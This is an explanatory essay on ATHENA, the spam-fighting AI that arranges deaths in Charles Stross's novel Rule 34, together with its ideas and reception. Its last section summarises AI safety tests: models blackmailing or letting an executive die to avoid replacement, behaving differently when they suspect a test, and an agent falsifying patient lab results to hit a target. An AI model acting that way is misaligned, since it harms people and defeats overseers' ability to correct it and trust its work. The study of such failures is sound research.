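# ATHENA in Charles Stross's Rule 34: an anti-spam system that kills spammers

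## What happens in Rule 34, and what does ATHENA do?

*Rule 34* is a science fiction crime novel by the British writer Charles Stross. Ace in the United States and Orbit in Britain published it in July 2011 as a loose sequel to *Halting State* (2007), and the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Stross, Charles* classes both books as near-future police procedurals. The story is set mostly in Edinburgh, in an independent Scotland, in about 2023. Detectives investigate the bizarre deaths of several spammers, people who send bulk unsolicited advertising, and find that an anti-spam system, ATHENA, arranged them. The title comes from the internet saying that if something exists, there is pornography of it. The novel was shortlisted for the Arthur C. Clarke Award, a British science fiction prize (Locus, *2012 Clarke Award Finalists*, 2012). Stross dropped a planned third book in December 2013, after Edward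 Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance, because too much of the series' invented future had already happened.

Three terms from AI research help describe ATHENA. A system's objective is what its builders design it to increase or reduce. Optimization means searching for the action that scores best on that objective. AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want it to. An ordinary spam filter's objective is to keep junk out of an inbox, and it can do little more than deliver or block a message. ATHENA has a similar objective, but it can also act on people and machines.

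### The investigation

*Rule 34* is set in a 2023 in which the entire world is "drowning in a sea of attention-grabbing unregulated unethical untruthful spamvertising", a passage quoted in Word to the Wise's *The Internet is for Spam* (2013). In *Police Procedurals, the Internet and Porn*, Stross recalls that he started in 2010 by asking what police work would involve in 2022, once 3D printers were everywhere and organized criminals had caught up with modern business methods.

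The main detective is Inspector Liz Kavanaugh, 38, whose career stalled five years earlier when she backed the wrong side in an internal dispute. She runs the Innovative Crimes Investigation Unit, or Rule 34 Squad, which looks for strange internet crazes before people imitate them in real life, according to Cory Doctorow in Boing Boing's *Stross's Rule 34* (2011). The publisher, Penguin Random House, describes her case as the deaths of three ex-convicts, in Germany, Italy and Scotland, who had all been arrested for spamming, and says the investigation is more about "what" the killer is than who. The second Edinburgh victim, according to Kirkus Reviews' *RULE 34*, is a shady accountant found shrink-wrapped to a bed of obsolete banknotes.

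The Toymaker, a violent and mentally ill enforcer for a criminal network called the Organization, has come to Edinburgh to get rid of its incompetent staff and hire better people. His first two candidates are also the first two victims in Liz's investigation, so ATHENA's killings disrupt his recruiting some time before he has any idea what is causing them.

The third strand follows Anwar Hussein, a small-time internet criminal recently released from prison. A pub acquaintance nicknamed the Gnome talks him into becoming honorary consul for Issyk-Kulistan, a bankrupt new republic in Central Asia. Deighton (2013), in *Rule 34 by Charles Stross*, calls it a "sock puppet country". The io9 review, Gizmodo's *Your country is a shell corporation...*, explains that with banks tightly regulated, a country can serve as a shell company onto which others unload national debt. Anwar's duties are to hand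 out bags of bread mix and to help a visitor called John Christie, which is an alias of the Toymaker.

The Gnome is Adam MacDonald, a professor of informatics, and Kirkus Reviews names him as the inventor of ATHENA. Rex Allen, in Curled Up's *Rule 34* review, describes him as one of several researchers responsible for it and says that the case begins to make sense once Liz and her colleagues meet him. MacDonald lectures Liz on AI, and the reviewer at Kara.Reviews, in *Rule 34*, interprets the lecture as a denial that the singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence beyond human control, is coming. The novel generally plays down AI research. Rucker (2013), in *Charles Stross's RULE 34*, quotes lines from it saying that people stop calling something artificial intelligence as soon as they understand how to do it, and that researchers have little interest in "reinventing human consciousness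 in a box" because grants pay for applications. ATHENA is one of those applications. Unusually, programs of its kind locate their sense of self in a human being instead of in themselves.

ATHENA's builders wanted it to stop spam. Kirkus Reviews calls it a "spam-killer app", and Gizmodo calls it an experimental botnet (a program spread across many networked computers) for stopping spammers. It is less clear whether anyone authorised it to kill. In *Nudge Science Fiction II*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2012) describes "a spam filter run amok", which implies that nobody did, and he attributes the choice of victims to the system's own parameters. Alexandra Pierce, who reviewed the book for Strange Horizons, thought the novel never properly identifies the person responsible for the deaths. The two accounts are compatible, because if no human ordered the killings, the novel has no such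 person to identify.

### How ATHENA kills

ATHENA has no body, and it works through people and equipment that are already in place. In Farrell's account, which is the clearest, ATHENA starts by modelling individuals, working out each person's weaknesses and likely reactions to a given prompt. The novel's premise is that people have much less free will than they suppose, and that much of what feels like a conscious decision is a justification after the fact. If so, ATHENA can use a good enough model of a person to control them.

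ATHENA uses the models to choose its targets, the spammers and online con artists its parameters mark for removal. Allen's list of the dead in Curled Up also includes identity thieves and users of child pornography, so the category seems to widen as the book goes on. ATHENA also uses the models to find other people who can bring about a target's death. It changes the cues they respond to and feeds the paranoia of those who are already unstable. None of them needs to know that ATHENA exists or that they are taking part in a killing.

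Allen writes that each victim dies at the "hands" of a household appliance, in what might look to an untrained eye like a domestic accident. ATHENA arranges the circumstances so that the death seems to happen by chance. In the wider plot, the same technique draws Liz, Anwar and the Toymaker together through what Gizmodo describes as coincidences too carefully engineered for any human mind to have crafted. In Farrell's reading, the police unwillingly become an arm of a set of online algorithms that are now very good at modelling people and organisations. A reader who replied to his essay added that ATHENA steers unpleasant people into one another's way so that they cancel each other out.

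The novel presents its first death from the police's point of view. In the opening chapter, which Worlds Without End's *Rule 34* page reprints, Liz is at the end of her shift when a sergeant, Jason McDougall, asks her to come to a town house where a cleaner has found the owner dead. The dead man, Michael Blair, 49, served five years for illegal online advertising and selling unlicensed medicines, and forfeited 2 million euros. He is lying on his bathroom floor, bound and partly dressed in fetish gear, attached by a hose to an antique Soviet colonic irrigation machine. McDougall first guesses that Blair did it to himself.

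Liz disagrees, for two reasons. Blair could hardly have tied himself up and then fallen on the hose, so at least one other person took part. His old trade also bothers her, and she would bet that the laboratory will find something like Viagra, the sort of drug he used to advertise, in the fluid. She records the case as probable culpable homicide, roughly the Scottish equivalent of manslaughter. But there is little evidence of a killer. The home-security firm reports only one visitor in the previous two hours, the cleaner.

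Her bet is right. Doctorow reports that somebody had slipped a mixture of badly interacting drugs, including Viagra, into the machine. Everything else in the room was Blair's own. To arrange this, ATHENA would have needed to know about his criminal record, which put him in the target class, and his private habit of regularly putting a large volume of liquid into his body. Madeline Ashby's review for Reactor calls the deaths "contrapasso-style", after the punishments in Dante's *Inferno* that mirror the sins. The term fits a seller of dubious pills killed by dubious pills well. On its own, the death could have passed for a sordid accident. The number of similar deaths is the evidence against coincidence. Liz notices the resemblance to others in Germany and Italy, and a European police officer, Kemal Aslan, arrives with more cases.

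### The ending and the narrator

Almost the whole novel is written in the second person and the present tense, with Liz, Anwar, the Toymaker and several minor characters each addressed as "you" in turn. Deighton thought the device gave the story immediacy and pace, but *Charles Stross, Rule 34 (2011)* (David's Book World, 2012) found that it fixed attention on action and kept the characters' inner lives at a distance. In *Halting State*, whose plot concerned online games, the "you" could pass for the voice of a game tutorial. Christian Sauvé, in *Rule 34, Charles Stross*, finds that excuse weaker in *Rule 34*, and says that towards the end the book becomes a game of "Who is narrating this?"

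The last pages introduce a new viewpoint, which Rucker identifies as the stream of consciousness of an intelligent program. ATHENA has by then fixed its identity on the Toymaker, and in Farrell's account it is trying to escape a self that has become stifling. The closing lines describe a panopticon, a system of total surveillance, that "misses nothing" and is starting to fight crime. Farrell expects ATHENA to interpret that task as broadly as possible. He describes the outcome as a singularity by stealth, in which humans survive as parts of a society that an AI keeps adjusting.

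ATHENA's choice of the Toymaker puzzled some readers. One, in the discussion under Farrell's essay, called the conclusion unjustifiable and asked why a system that exists to suppress criminals would model its identity on a man it knew was a psychopath. Another, who said they were confused by the ending and didn't have the book at hand, suggested that the Toymaker was useful to ATHENA as both a target and a tool. That would explain ATHENA's interest in him, but it hardly explains why it modeled its identity on him.

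Farrell's most interesting proposal is that ATHENA has been narrating the story all along. He takes the idea from *The Difference Engine* (1990), by William Gibson and Bruce Sterling, which he reads as a machine's account of the events that led to its own creation. When a commenter attacked that reading, Farrell cited an interview in which Sterling describes the book's machine narrator. The interview confirms his reading of *The Difference Engine* but leaves open whether *Rule 34* works the same way. Farrell says that he may be misreading the final pages of *Rule 34*, that he has not asked Stross, and that his view of the novel is "eminently open to challenge".

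The first chapter offers him some support. Partway through Liz's walk home, a voice breaks in with "Let's have a look at you, shall we?" and recites her age, birthplace, degrees, examinations and promotions, giving her age at most of the steps, much as a computer might read out a personnel file. A human narrator could do the same for comic effect, so the passage is weak evidence. But if ATHENA is speaking, there is a reason for the second person. A system that models people would produce sentences telling them what they are doing and why, and the narration puts the reader in the position of ATHENA's subjects throughout the book. The reviewer at Kara.Reviews, who also noticed a few chapters in the first person, says without giving it away that the narration has a reason that makes sense by the end.

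Pierce noticed the hint about the narrator but was not satisfied, because "it did not, in the end, explain anything". She had already connected the "you" with the novel's discussion of free will, since a reader who is told what to do and feel has no more say than the characters do. She objects that the ending introduces a new point of view at the last moment and leaves the responsibility for the deaths and the future of policing unresolved, which she describes as "like missing a step on stairs". Farrell's reading explains who the narrator is, but not what ATHENA will do next. Farrell was looking forward to learning that from the third book, which Stross never wrote.

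Reviewers also disagree about whether ATHENA is conscious. Gizmodo's reviewer writes that the tangle of financial trickery and organized crime around Issyk-Kulistan seems to have made it conscious. The reviewer at Kara.Reviews considers it more rudimentary than the conscious machines of popular films, but closer to Skynet, the hostile military computer of the *Terminator* series, than to AIs with human-like personalities. Rucker thinks most of the novel shows how far a large database and clever search software can go towards the illusion of intelligence, and regards the program's inner monologue as a late indulgence. Farrell holds that ATHENA is not self-aware in the usual sense, but adds that people are not self-aware in the way they imagine either, and grants it a "decidedly unorthodox form of consciousness". Much of the disagreement depends on what each reviewer means by consciousness.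 The novel gives support to both sides, since MacDonald's lecture plays down machine minds but the final chapter is written from inside one.

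## Where did Stross get the idea of a spam filter with a mind?

ATHENA combines two ideas that Stross also argued for in non-fiction in the months before the novel came out. The first is that the contest between spammers and spam filters might produce machine intelligence. The second is that a machine's sense of self could be located in a person, an idea he credits to the Canadian science fiction writer Karl Schroeder.

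### The spamularity

Stross made the argument about spam in a blog post, "It's made out of meat", on 22 December 2010. The linguist Mark Liberman quoted it at length the next day in Language Log's *The case of the missing spamularity*. Stross starts from the writer Vernor Vinge's description of the singularity. If people can build a machine as intelligent as they are, they can speed it up with more hardware, and machines cleverer than any human may soon follow. Stross grants for the sake of argument that this is plausible and that ordinary computers can be intelligent, then argues that such an intelligence would first appear in spam.

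Stross's reasoning depends on the Turing test. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine succeeds if the judge can't tell which is which. Stross thinks that spammers and filter developers have unintentionally set up a crude version of this game. Spammers write software that disguises advertisements as personal messages, and filter developers write software that tries to tell people's messages from a bot's. When the filters improve, only the more human-looking spam gets through, so spammers need better generators, which then force developers to build better filters. Stross compares the two sides to predators and prey that evolve in response to each other. He concludes that if language-using AI is possible at all, this contest leads to the "Spamularity", a world where "parasitic viral payloads pretending to be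 meat" (people) dominate discourse.

It is a much easier test than Turing's. A filter usually sees a message once and can't ask its author a question.

The idea predates *Rule 34*. *Spam Will Lead To Artificial Intelligence* (2004), a blog post from almost seven years earlier, noted that spammers had begun using Markov chains, which choose each word according to the words before it, to generate text. It predicted that filters would start analysing grammar and that spammers would respond with better sentence generators. A character in a short story in Communications of the ACM proposes evolving artificial intelligence on purpose, using bots that try to pass as human in people's inboxes and chat rooms. Each bot reports how long it lasted before somebody deleted it, and the longest survivors produce the next generation.

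*Rule 34* contains the argument too. Rucker quotes a passage in which AI programs write drivel purely to fool the filters, and "slowly but surely the Turing Test war proceeds". A reader replying to Rucker remembered that Stross's blog was getting a lot of spam at the time. In the novel, though, the mind develops in the filter rather than in the programs that write spam. Charles Gaulke, commenting on Liberman's post, gave a good reason to expect that. A spammer can get past a filter with patternless gibberish, which takes no intelligence to produce, but a filter has to catch both the gibberish and the clever imitations, which even people sometimes fail to do.

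### Was spam getting any smarter?

Liberman objected that, as far as he could see, the spam in his filters was no harder to distinguish from real messages than before. None of it was as clever as SCIgen, a program that had been writing nonsense computer science papers five years earlier. He reproduced three comments that a program had evidently made by swapping synonyms into one template, so that "my kinfolk is frank" in one became "my folk is frankfurter" in another. He wrote that the program would have got a C, "out of pity", as homework in an undergraduate AI class twenty years earlier.

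He suspected that spammers gain much more from sending many messages than from writing good ones, and that the qualities they do work on have little to do with seeming human. One commenter compared spam to fish, which lay so many eggs that a few offspring survive without needing to be clever. Scientific American's *Spam*, an excerpt from a history of the subject, similarly describes how spammers had to send many more messages once filters caught the vast majority of them. On this account, better filters can lead to more spam without making it smarter.

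Another commenter defended Stross by saying that he had only predicted where AI would emerge, not claimed that it already had. This defense is fair, but it doesn't cover Stross's statement that spam gets more subtly targeted "with each iteration". He was describing what was already happening, and Liberman's examples count against it.

Recent measurements can be compared with both views. For *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (2025), Hao, Tran and colleagues worked with the security company Barracuda on unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They trained detectors to recognise text written by large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They estimated how often the detectors gave false alarms by assuming that people had written nearly all the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to Barracuda's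 *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), AI wrote 51% of the spam by April 2025. The share was only 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee for a money transfer.

Other counts differ widely. SecureWorld's *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security* covers an industry report that put AI-generated phishing (emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money) at 1% to 4% of the attacks that filters detected until late 2025, and at 56% of the attacks that got past filters in December 2025. Because these percentages cover different sets of attacks, the jump between them is hard to interpret.

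Stross was right that machines would write much of the world's spam, but he was wrong about how it would happen. Language models came from general research on predicting text, and spammers adopted them once they were publicly available. In 2010, a commenter named Barry on Liberman's post expected something like this. He pointed out that people were inventing each new trick for both spam and filters, so the problem of building a system that could invent its own was likely to be "cracked by actual AI researchers before it's cracked by spammers".

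Language models also help filter email. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has added them to its email security tools. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), the general-purpose model Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false positives.

Liberman's point about economics has held up better, although it is weakening. Barracuda found that attackers mostly use AI to polish their English and to produce reworded variants to test against each other. The AI-written emails conveyed about as much urgency as the human-written ones, which suggests that the underlying tactics hadn't changed. Some attackers still don't try to seem human. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) describes a technique for influencing a filter's verdict with harmless text hidden from the recipient.

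High-quality spam has become very cheap, however. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent test emails to 7,700 participants. Their system searched the web for information about each person and wrote a message to match, for about $0.03 per email. These messages got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing, whether a human or a model had written the generic version. The personal details seem to have mattered more than fluent prose, and the "personalized, individualized wrappers" in Stross's post were supposed to work the same way. A million such emails would still cost $30,000, so for the cheapest kinds of spam, sending more messages may remain more profitable than sending better ones.

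In 2010, Stross used his word "spamularity" to describe a route to real machine intelligence. He has since used it to mean endless spam generators that convince gullible people that the generators are intelligent. Posting as cstross in *THOUGHT FOR THE DAY*, he wrote that the singularity "has been cancelled" and that the world is getting the spamularity instead.

### A self located in someone else

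Stross explained the second idea in an essay of June 2011, a month before *Rule 34* came out. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) gives its title as "Three arguments against the singularity", and CodeProject reprints the text. In the essay he doubts that we will see superintelligent machines or copy human minds into computers, and he also doubts the theory that people already live in a simulation. In the passage on Schroeder, he says that people want machines that understand hints and do human work, but a conscious machine might deserve rights, and then switching it off might be murder. It might also have wishes of its own, and Stross doesn't want his self-driving car to argue with him about where they are going.

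His solution begins with a theory that consciousness is a mechanism for modelling a body's internal states, including the modelling itself. Most people model themselves. But Stross says some people with neurological damage project their sense of identity onto an external object, and others are convinced they are dead although they know their body is alive. He infers that the self a mind models may not have to be the body or machine that does the modelling. If so, engineers could build an AI that models the human it works for as its self. It would experience that person's needs as its own and have no separate self with competing interests.

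Stross concludes that such an AI might endanger its human by accident, but would be no more likely to turn on that person deliberately than people are to shoot themselves. He also thinks it would have no more urge to make itself superintelligent than a person's right hand has to go exploring without them.

The medical evidence for this is thin, and Stross cites no cases or studies. Cotard's syndrome, the delusion of being dead, is real, but it only shows that a person's model of themselves can go badly wrong. Attaching such a model to somebody else, reliably and by design, would be a much bigger step. The comparison with suicide is also not very reassuring, since some people do kill themselves. Stross half concedes this at the end of the essay, writing that people are only at risk of disaster "if we harbour self-destructive impulses". Nobody is obliged to build AI this way, either. A commenter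 named Simon replied that if self-regarding AI is possible, somebody will build it, and that he would do it himself.

### The Toymaker as a test case

Stross used the idea in *Rule 34*, where AI programs "project the seat of their identity onto you", in a line quoted by Rucker. The novel is a hard test of the essay's claim. A re-targeted self gives an AI a reason to avoid harming one person, but the essay gives no reason for it to care about anyone else. Stross compares the AI to a right hand, but a right hand will hit someone if its owner wants it to. The spammers are all third parties, so an AI with its self fixed on someone else could kill them all without breaking Stross's rule.

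The essay also discusses a hypothetical AI assigned to a particular human. An anti-spam system works for everyone with an inbox, so it isn't clear whose needs it should adopt. ATHENA ends up adopting the Toymaker's. Strange Horizons quotes his view that violence is "a regrettable but necessary overhead on the balance sheet", and describes a woman who wonders, after sex with him, whether he would have stopped if she had used their agreed safeword. An AI that adopted this man's needs could easily be more dangerous than one with no self.

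The readers who argued about this choice under Farrell's essay, on the blog Crooked Timber, were partly arguing about what a re-targeted self is for. JamesH, who called the ending unjustifiable, would have accepted a psychopath who was obsessed with punishing wrongdoers, such as the comics writer Frank Miller's version of Batman. He assumed that ATHENA would pick someone who shared its purpose. Brainz, who suggested that the Toymaker was both a target and a tool, thought that ATHENA had planted the murderous aliases that help expose him. (John Christie, the alias he uses with Anwar, was also the name of a British serial killer hanged in 1953.)

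A third commenter, Latro, had the most complete answer. He argued that ATHENA tries to maximize some output and will use a psychopath if that gives better results. In his reading, the chapters from the Toymaker's point of view are ATHENA's running simulation of him, which it discards once he has served his purpose. This resolves JamesH's difficulty, because ATHENA can simulate a man without approving of him. But Stross's guarantee no longer holds, since an AI that models someone to steer him has no particular reason to keep him safe.

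Farrell describes ATHENA as struggling to free itself from a stifling identity. This fits the essay just as poorly, because the AI in the essay has no other self that could want to leave that identity.

Stross joined the discussion but didn't say why ATHENA chose the Toymaker. He did say that he had reversed some clichés about sexuality. The Toymaker is the only apparently "normal" heterosexual man in the book, the other main characters are LGBT and mostly well adjusted, and "it's the deviant, as usual, who doesn't survive". He seems to mean that the Toymaker dies. If so, even the person ATHENA identified with was not safe, though Stross's remark doesn't establish whether ATHENA had anything to do with the death.

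### Rucker's recipe for a self

Stross treats a machine's sense of self as something that engineers could leave out or move elsewhere. Rucker, a mathematician and novelist, also sees it as a matter of design, and thinks it would be "pretty easy" to give an effective AI system a conscious self. In his account, the program needs a symbol that stands for itself and a running simulation, or "movie", of that symbol in the world. As the program watches the movie, it records the symbol's feelings, and it adds both the watching and the record to the movie. Rucker took the idea from *The Feeling of What Happens*, by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. He admits that it took him several years to understand it and that he is still revising it.

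Rucker's version adds a stage, empathy, in which the program imagines another being's consciousness. He puts this after the self, whereas Stross's re-targeted AI would skip the self and start with the other person. ATHENA is a warning about both versions, since it uses its understanding of people to get them killed.

### Stross's other aims

Farrell suggested that *Rule 34* was a response to *The Difference Engine*. Stross answered that he had read that book only once, about 22 years earlier, and had forgotten everything in it that Farrell pointed to. This makes direct borrowing unlikely, though Stross said it didn't invalidate Farrell's analysis.

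He also said that the discussion had missed another major theme, the future of crime and policing, which he had been thinking about from roughly 2008 to 2010. He argued that criminology knows little about competent criminals because it studies the ones who got caught. Organized crime usually runs on dated or crude business models, and the Toymaker comes to Edinburgh to fix this. Stross thought that crime novelists, too, often relied on outdated ideas of police work. For *Rule 34* he looked at how policing had changed since the 1970s and extended the trend in a straight line into the near future.

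## Does ATHENA kill because it has no values?

Neither the contest between spam and filters nor the re-targeted self explains why ATHENA would kill anyone. The simplest explanation is that it values nothing except its objective. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. ATHENA chooses actions that reduce the amount of spam or, by the end of the book, crime.
2. Its objective gives no weight to a spammer's life. His death is a side effect, a consequence that the objective does not count.
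3. A dead spammer sends no more spam, so killing him reduces the amount.
4. ATHENA is good at finding and carrying out whichever action reduces the amount most.

It follows that ATHENA will kill a spammer whenever that works better than the alternatives, even without malice. The weakest point in this argument is the comparison, because killing has to work better than filtering the spammer's messages, tipping off the police or frightening him into quitting. It doesn't always do so in the novel, where Anwar is only "scared straight", as Shah8, a commenter on Farrell's essay, points out.

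### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a spammer sends 100 units of spam, and ATHENA scores each action by the units of spam it removes minus the units of resources it uses. Filtering removes 70 units and uses 5, which scores 65. Arranging the spammer's death removes all 100 and uses 10, which scores 90, so ATHENA arranges the death. Its designers could subtract a penalty for each death, but ATHENA would choose filtering only if the penalty exceeded 25.

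Now suppose the spammer sends 1,000 units, the filter still catches 70% and the costs stay the same.

| Units sent | Score for filtering | Score for an arranged death | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 − 5 = 65 | 100 − 10 = 90 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 700 − 5 = 695 | 1,000 − 10 = 990 | 295 |

In general, for a spammer who sends V units, the penalty has to exceed 0.3V − 5. Any fixed penalty therefore fails to protect spammers who send enough. A penalty of one million, for example, doesn't protect anyone who sends more than about 3.3 million units, and spammers do send messages by the million. A spammer who sends 16 units or fewer is safe without any penalty, because filtering him scores better than killing him.

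A better filter helps only up to a point. If it caught 95% of the spam and its penalty stayed the same, filtering and killing would tie at 100 units of spam, but at 1,000 units killing would again score higher, by 990 to 945. A fixed penalty for killing can work if the designers know the most that any one death could gain and set the penalty higher than that. This is hard to do for a system whose task grows from spam to crime in general, because a single death might then prevent many things to which the designers had not assigned a value.

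The designers could forbid killing outright, so that no score is high enough to justify an exception. It would then be hard to define what counts as killing. ATHENA works through other people and their appliances, so a rule that covers only its direct acts would permit every death in the book. Each step towards a death might be an ordinary message or delivery.

The rule would have to cover deaths that ATHENA foresees, whoever does the killing. But a system that deals with millions of people will foresee that almost anything it does makes somebody's death slightly more or less likely, so a rule against raising the risk at all would stop it from doing anything. A rule that banned only risks above a threshold would let it divide one large risk into many small ones.

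A narrower rule, giving ATHENA no credit for spam that stops because somebody died, might do better. The arranged death would then score −10, and filtering would score higher however much spam the spammer sends. ATHENA would still get full credit, though, for putting him in a coma. The designers could add a rule about comas, but they would have to think of each such harm before ATHENA found it.

### Other explanations of the killings

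Shah8 saw something closer to morality in ATHENA's choices, reading the filter as forcing two-faced people to show only one face and the novel as being about "not being able to tell lies without consequence". Several details fit this reading. The deaths suit the victims' sins, and Anwar, who is more weak than wicked, is frightened rather than killed. The victims also come to include users of child pornography, which doesn't in itself involve sending spam, so a system that counted only spam would have no reason to kill them.

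Michael Blair's death fits less well with the idea that ATHENA punishes wrongdoers. He had already served his sentence, and a system that punished people might be expected to take that into account, while one that predicted future spam would not. He was also one of the Toymaker's intended recruits, which suggests that what he was about to do mattered more than his past crimes. Prediction doesn't explain the irony of his death as easily, since a less fitting drug than Viagra would presumably have killed him too, though Stross may simply have enjoyed the joke.

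In a comment on Farrell's essay, the political scientist Daniel Nexon suggested that the spam filter is "doing what a state does". On one account, states began as protection rackets, and Nexon imagined one that protects civilization from spam. Farrell replied with a title for the argument, "War Making and State-Making as Building Better Spam-Filters", a play on the sociologist Charles Tilly's essay comparing state-making with organized crime. Nexon hadn't yet read *Rule 34* and based his comment on *Halting State*.

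His suggestion fits the last page, where an all-seeing system begins to fight crime, better than it fits the killings. People have to know about a protection racket before they will pay it, and a state that wants to deter crime has to make its punishments known. ATHENA's killings look like accidents, and a death that nobody recognises as a punishment can't deter anyone. Another commenter, Matt, thought ATHENA was more effective than a human killer because its victims' deaths looked like funny coincidences. He compared the killings to the retailer Target's advertising. Pregnant customers disliked promotions that were obviously aimed at them, but used the same promotions when Target mixed them with random products.

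The human police in the novel also have a more modest aim than ATHENA and tolerate some crime, which ATHENA shows little sign of doing. *If It Exists…* (2016), a blog review, describes Liz's job as managing crime without hoping to end it, by watching the data and deciding which ills people can live with.

A fourth explanation blames the people who built ATHENA. *If It Exists…* describes spam programs and filters that can rewrite themselves, and says people have to "take their hands off of the steering wheel" to keep up. The reviewer, who was still trying to work out the plot, thought that the conspirators behind Issyk-Kulistan had created or reprogrammed the AI, which then widened its mission to all crime, including theirs. The reviewer also considered whether there were two AIs, one fighting crime and one creating it, but preferred the explanation with one.

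Gwen Nicodemus, who reviewed the novel on Goodreads in 2013, gives a different account. In her version, the criminal network that wanted ATHENA needs spam to advertise its illegal businesses, so it wants filters that stop its competitors' spam and bots that get its own through. A group of mostly academics starts by analysing spam and moves into social engineering, the manipulation of people. Their AI reads people's email and social networks to find out who is at risk of what. Then, she writes, "the AI got smart and conscious and started killing."

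Nicodemus makes consciousness the turning point, but Stross apparently doesn't. In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Charles Stross* (2025), he lists "non-sentient AI taking an alarming role in human relationships" among the novel's subjects, and calls it a near miss at predicting a present full of language models. He was speaking from memory and dated the novel to 2009, two years too early. Still, the remark is consistent with Farrell's view that ATHENA isn't self-aware in the usual sense, and the four-step argument doesn't require consciousness.

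The novel best supports a mixed answer. ATHENA's makers gave it far too much reach, which made it able to kill, and it does so because it gives no weight to its victims' lives. An ordinary spam filter doesn't value spammers' lives either, but it can only block their email.

"No values" is still a little too strong, because by the end ATHENA's objective includes fighting crime, which requires some standard of what people shouldn't do. Its own murders are crimes too, but it might calculate that each one prevents more crime than it adds. Latro, the commenter who read ATHENA as a maximizer, imagined it accepting any method that left crime down by 0.0000001%. Or it might count only recorded crimes, so making a murder look like an accident would improve its score.

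### The paperclip maximizer

The best-known story about optimization without values is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. In Stinson's retelling in *Raising an AI Teenager*, a factory programs a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible. It uses up the planet's resources, expands into space and kills anyone who interferes. ATHENA is a much smaller threat. Its task is narrow, it works inside society and it kills selectively. People die in Bostrom's story because they are in the way or use resources the AI could turn into paperclips, whereas ATHENA's victims produce the spam it is meant to reduce.

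These differences weaken some of Stinson's objections when applied to ATHENA. She argues that a paperclip maximizer would depend on mines, ports, power grids and software updates, and therefore on human labour. It would have to automate all of this or win people's cooperation, which would require understanding their goals and values. ATHENA doesn't need to replace anyone, since it uses people who are going about their own business and don't know they are helping. Because it runs on other people's networks, it also has a reason to leave most of society working.

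Stinson also finds it odd that an AI clever enough to manipulate people would fail to realise that nobody wants unlimited paperclips. Similarly, ATHENA surely knows enough about people to predict that they would object to murder. But a system that knows what people want has no reason to do it unless that is part of its objective. Stinson replies that a superintelligence must, by definition, be able to choose its goals and consider questions about values. Even if that is right, ATHENA is a specialised program, so it doesn't have to meet that definition.

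Stross has applied the paperclip story to companies. In a 2017 talk, covered by Boing Boing (2017), he described corporations as "slow AIs" that optimize for growth above moral considerations. Mishra (2025) writes in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* that the talk changed how he thought about the subject.

*Rule 34* already contains a version of this idea. Adam Roberts's review in Strange Horizons quotes a passage in which "conscience-free predators" run hollowed-out companies, and maximizing short-term profit works "brilliantly" for executives who want promotion. Governments in the novel have responded with software that searches corporate messages for "pathological patterns" (quoted in Gizmodo), but they seem to have had no such check on ATHENA.

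### Tests on language models

Unlike an ordinary spam filter, a language model can explain why killing is wrong. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers. A fictional company gave each model a harmless business goal and let it read and send email by itself. The model then learned that the company planned to replace it or had plans that conflicted with its goal. In one scenario, it also learned that the executive responsible was having an affair, and Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs.

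In a more contrived scenario, closer to *Rule 34*, the executive was stuck in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic alert that would bring help. A majority of the models were willing to cancel it. Like ATHENA, they could kill without touching anyone, by changing what other people knew. But the executive's death would keep the model and its goal in place, whereas ATHENA's victims die because they send spam. The models' motive is closer to another point in Latro's comment, that ATHENA would kill its own developers if they might switch it off.

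The experiment was a stress test, and its rates don't predict how often models behave this way in real use, where Anthropic had seen no evidence of it. The models may also have noticed that the situation was artificial. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real, but in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tests a way of prompting models to reason through ethical problems, later repeated the blackmail scenario and another about leaking files to a competitor. None of the 48 runs included the harmful action, with or without the new prompt. The paper concludes that a real test needs "harder, less-public scenarios". A true rate of several percent could still produce zero in 48 runs, and the replication left out the scenario with the trapped executive.

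*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes situations closer to ATHENA's, in which a number goes up when an agent ignores something people value. The benchmark gave 12 models 40 office-like tasks, each with a performance target that conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules. In one task, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. The other 25 had a lab result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10.0. Minimax-M2.7 decided without evidence that these were probably data entry errors and overwrote all 25 results.

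Each task had two versions, one that demanded the result and one that only made it attractive. Four language models judged the runs. The share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine of the 12 models broke the rules in at least a quarter of their runs. Even when the prompt only made the result attractive, Grok 4.20 broke the rules in 56.4% of runs. Li and colleagues caution that these sandboxed tasks can't show how often agents misbehave in real use.

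The models also often judged their own actions unethical when asked afterwards. Teaching ATHENA that killing is wrong might therefore not stop it from killing, since these models could recognise a violation and had committed it anyway.

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, study agents that have clear rules and override them when they can't otherwise finish the task. They distinguish this from the older problem of a badly specified objective, where a system exploits something its designers forgot to include. If ATHENA's makers never told it not to kill, it belongs with the older problem. Jiang and Tang criticise *Agentic Misalignment* and similar work for relying on fictional settings, and they first tested agents on an everyday task, planning trips. The agents kept to fewer of their constraints when the task ran past fifty steps or the tools became unreliable.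 Compliance fell more for requirements the user had stated outright, such as a budget, than for common-sense ones.

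## How have writers on AI alignment used the novel?

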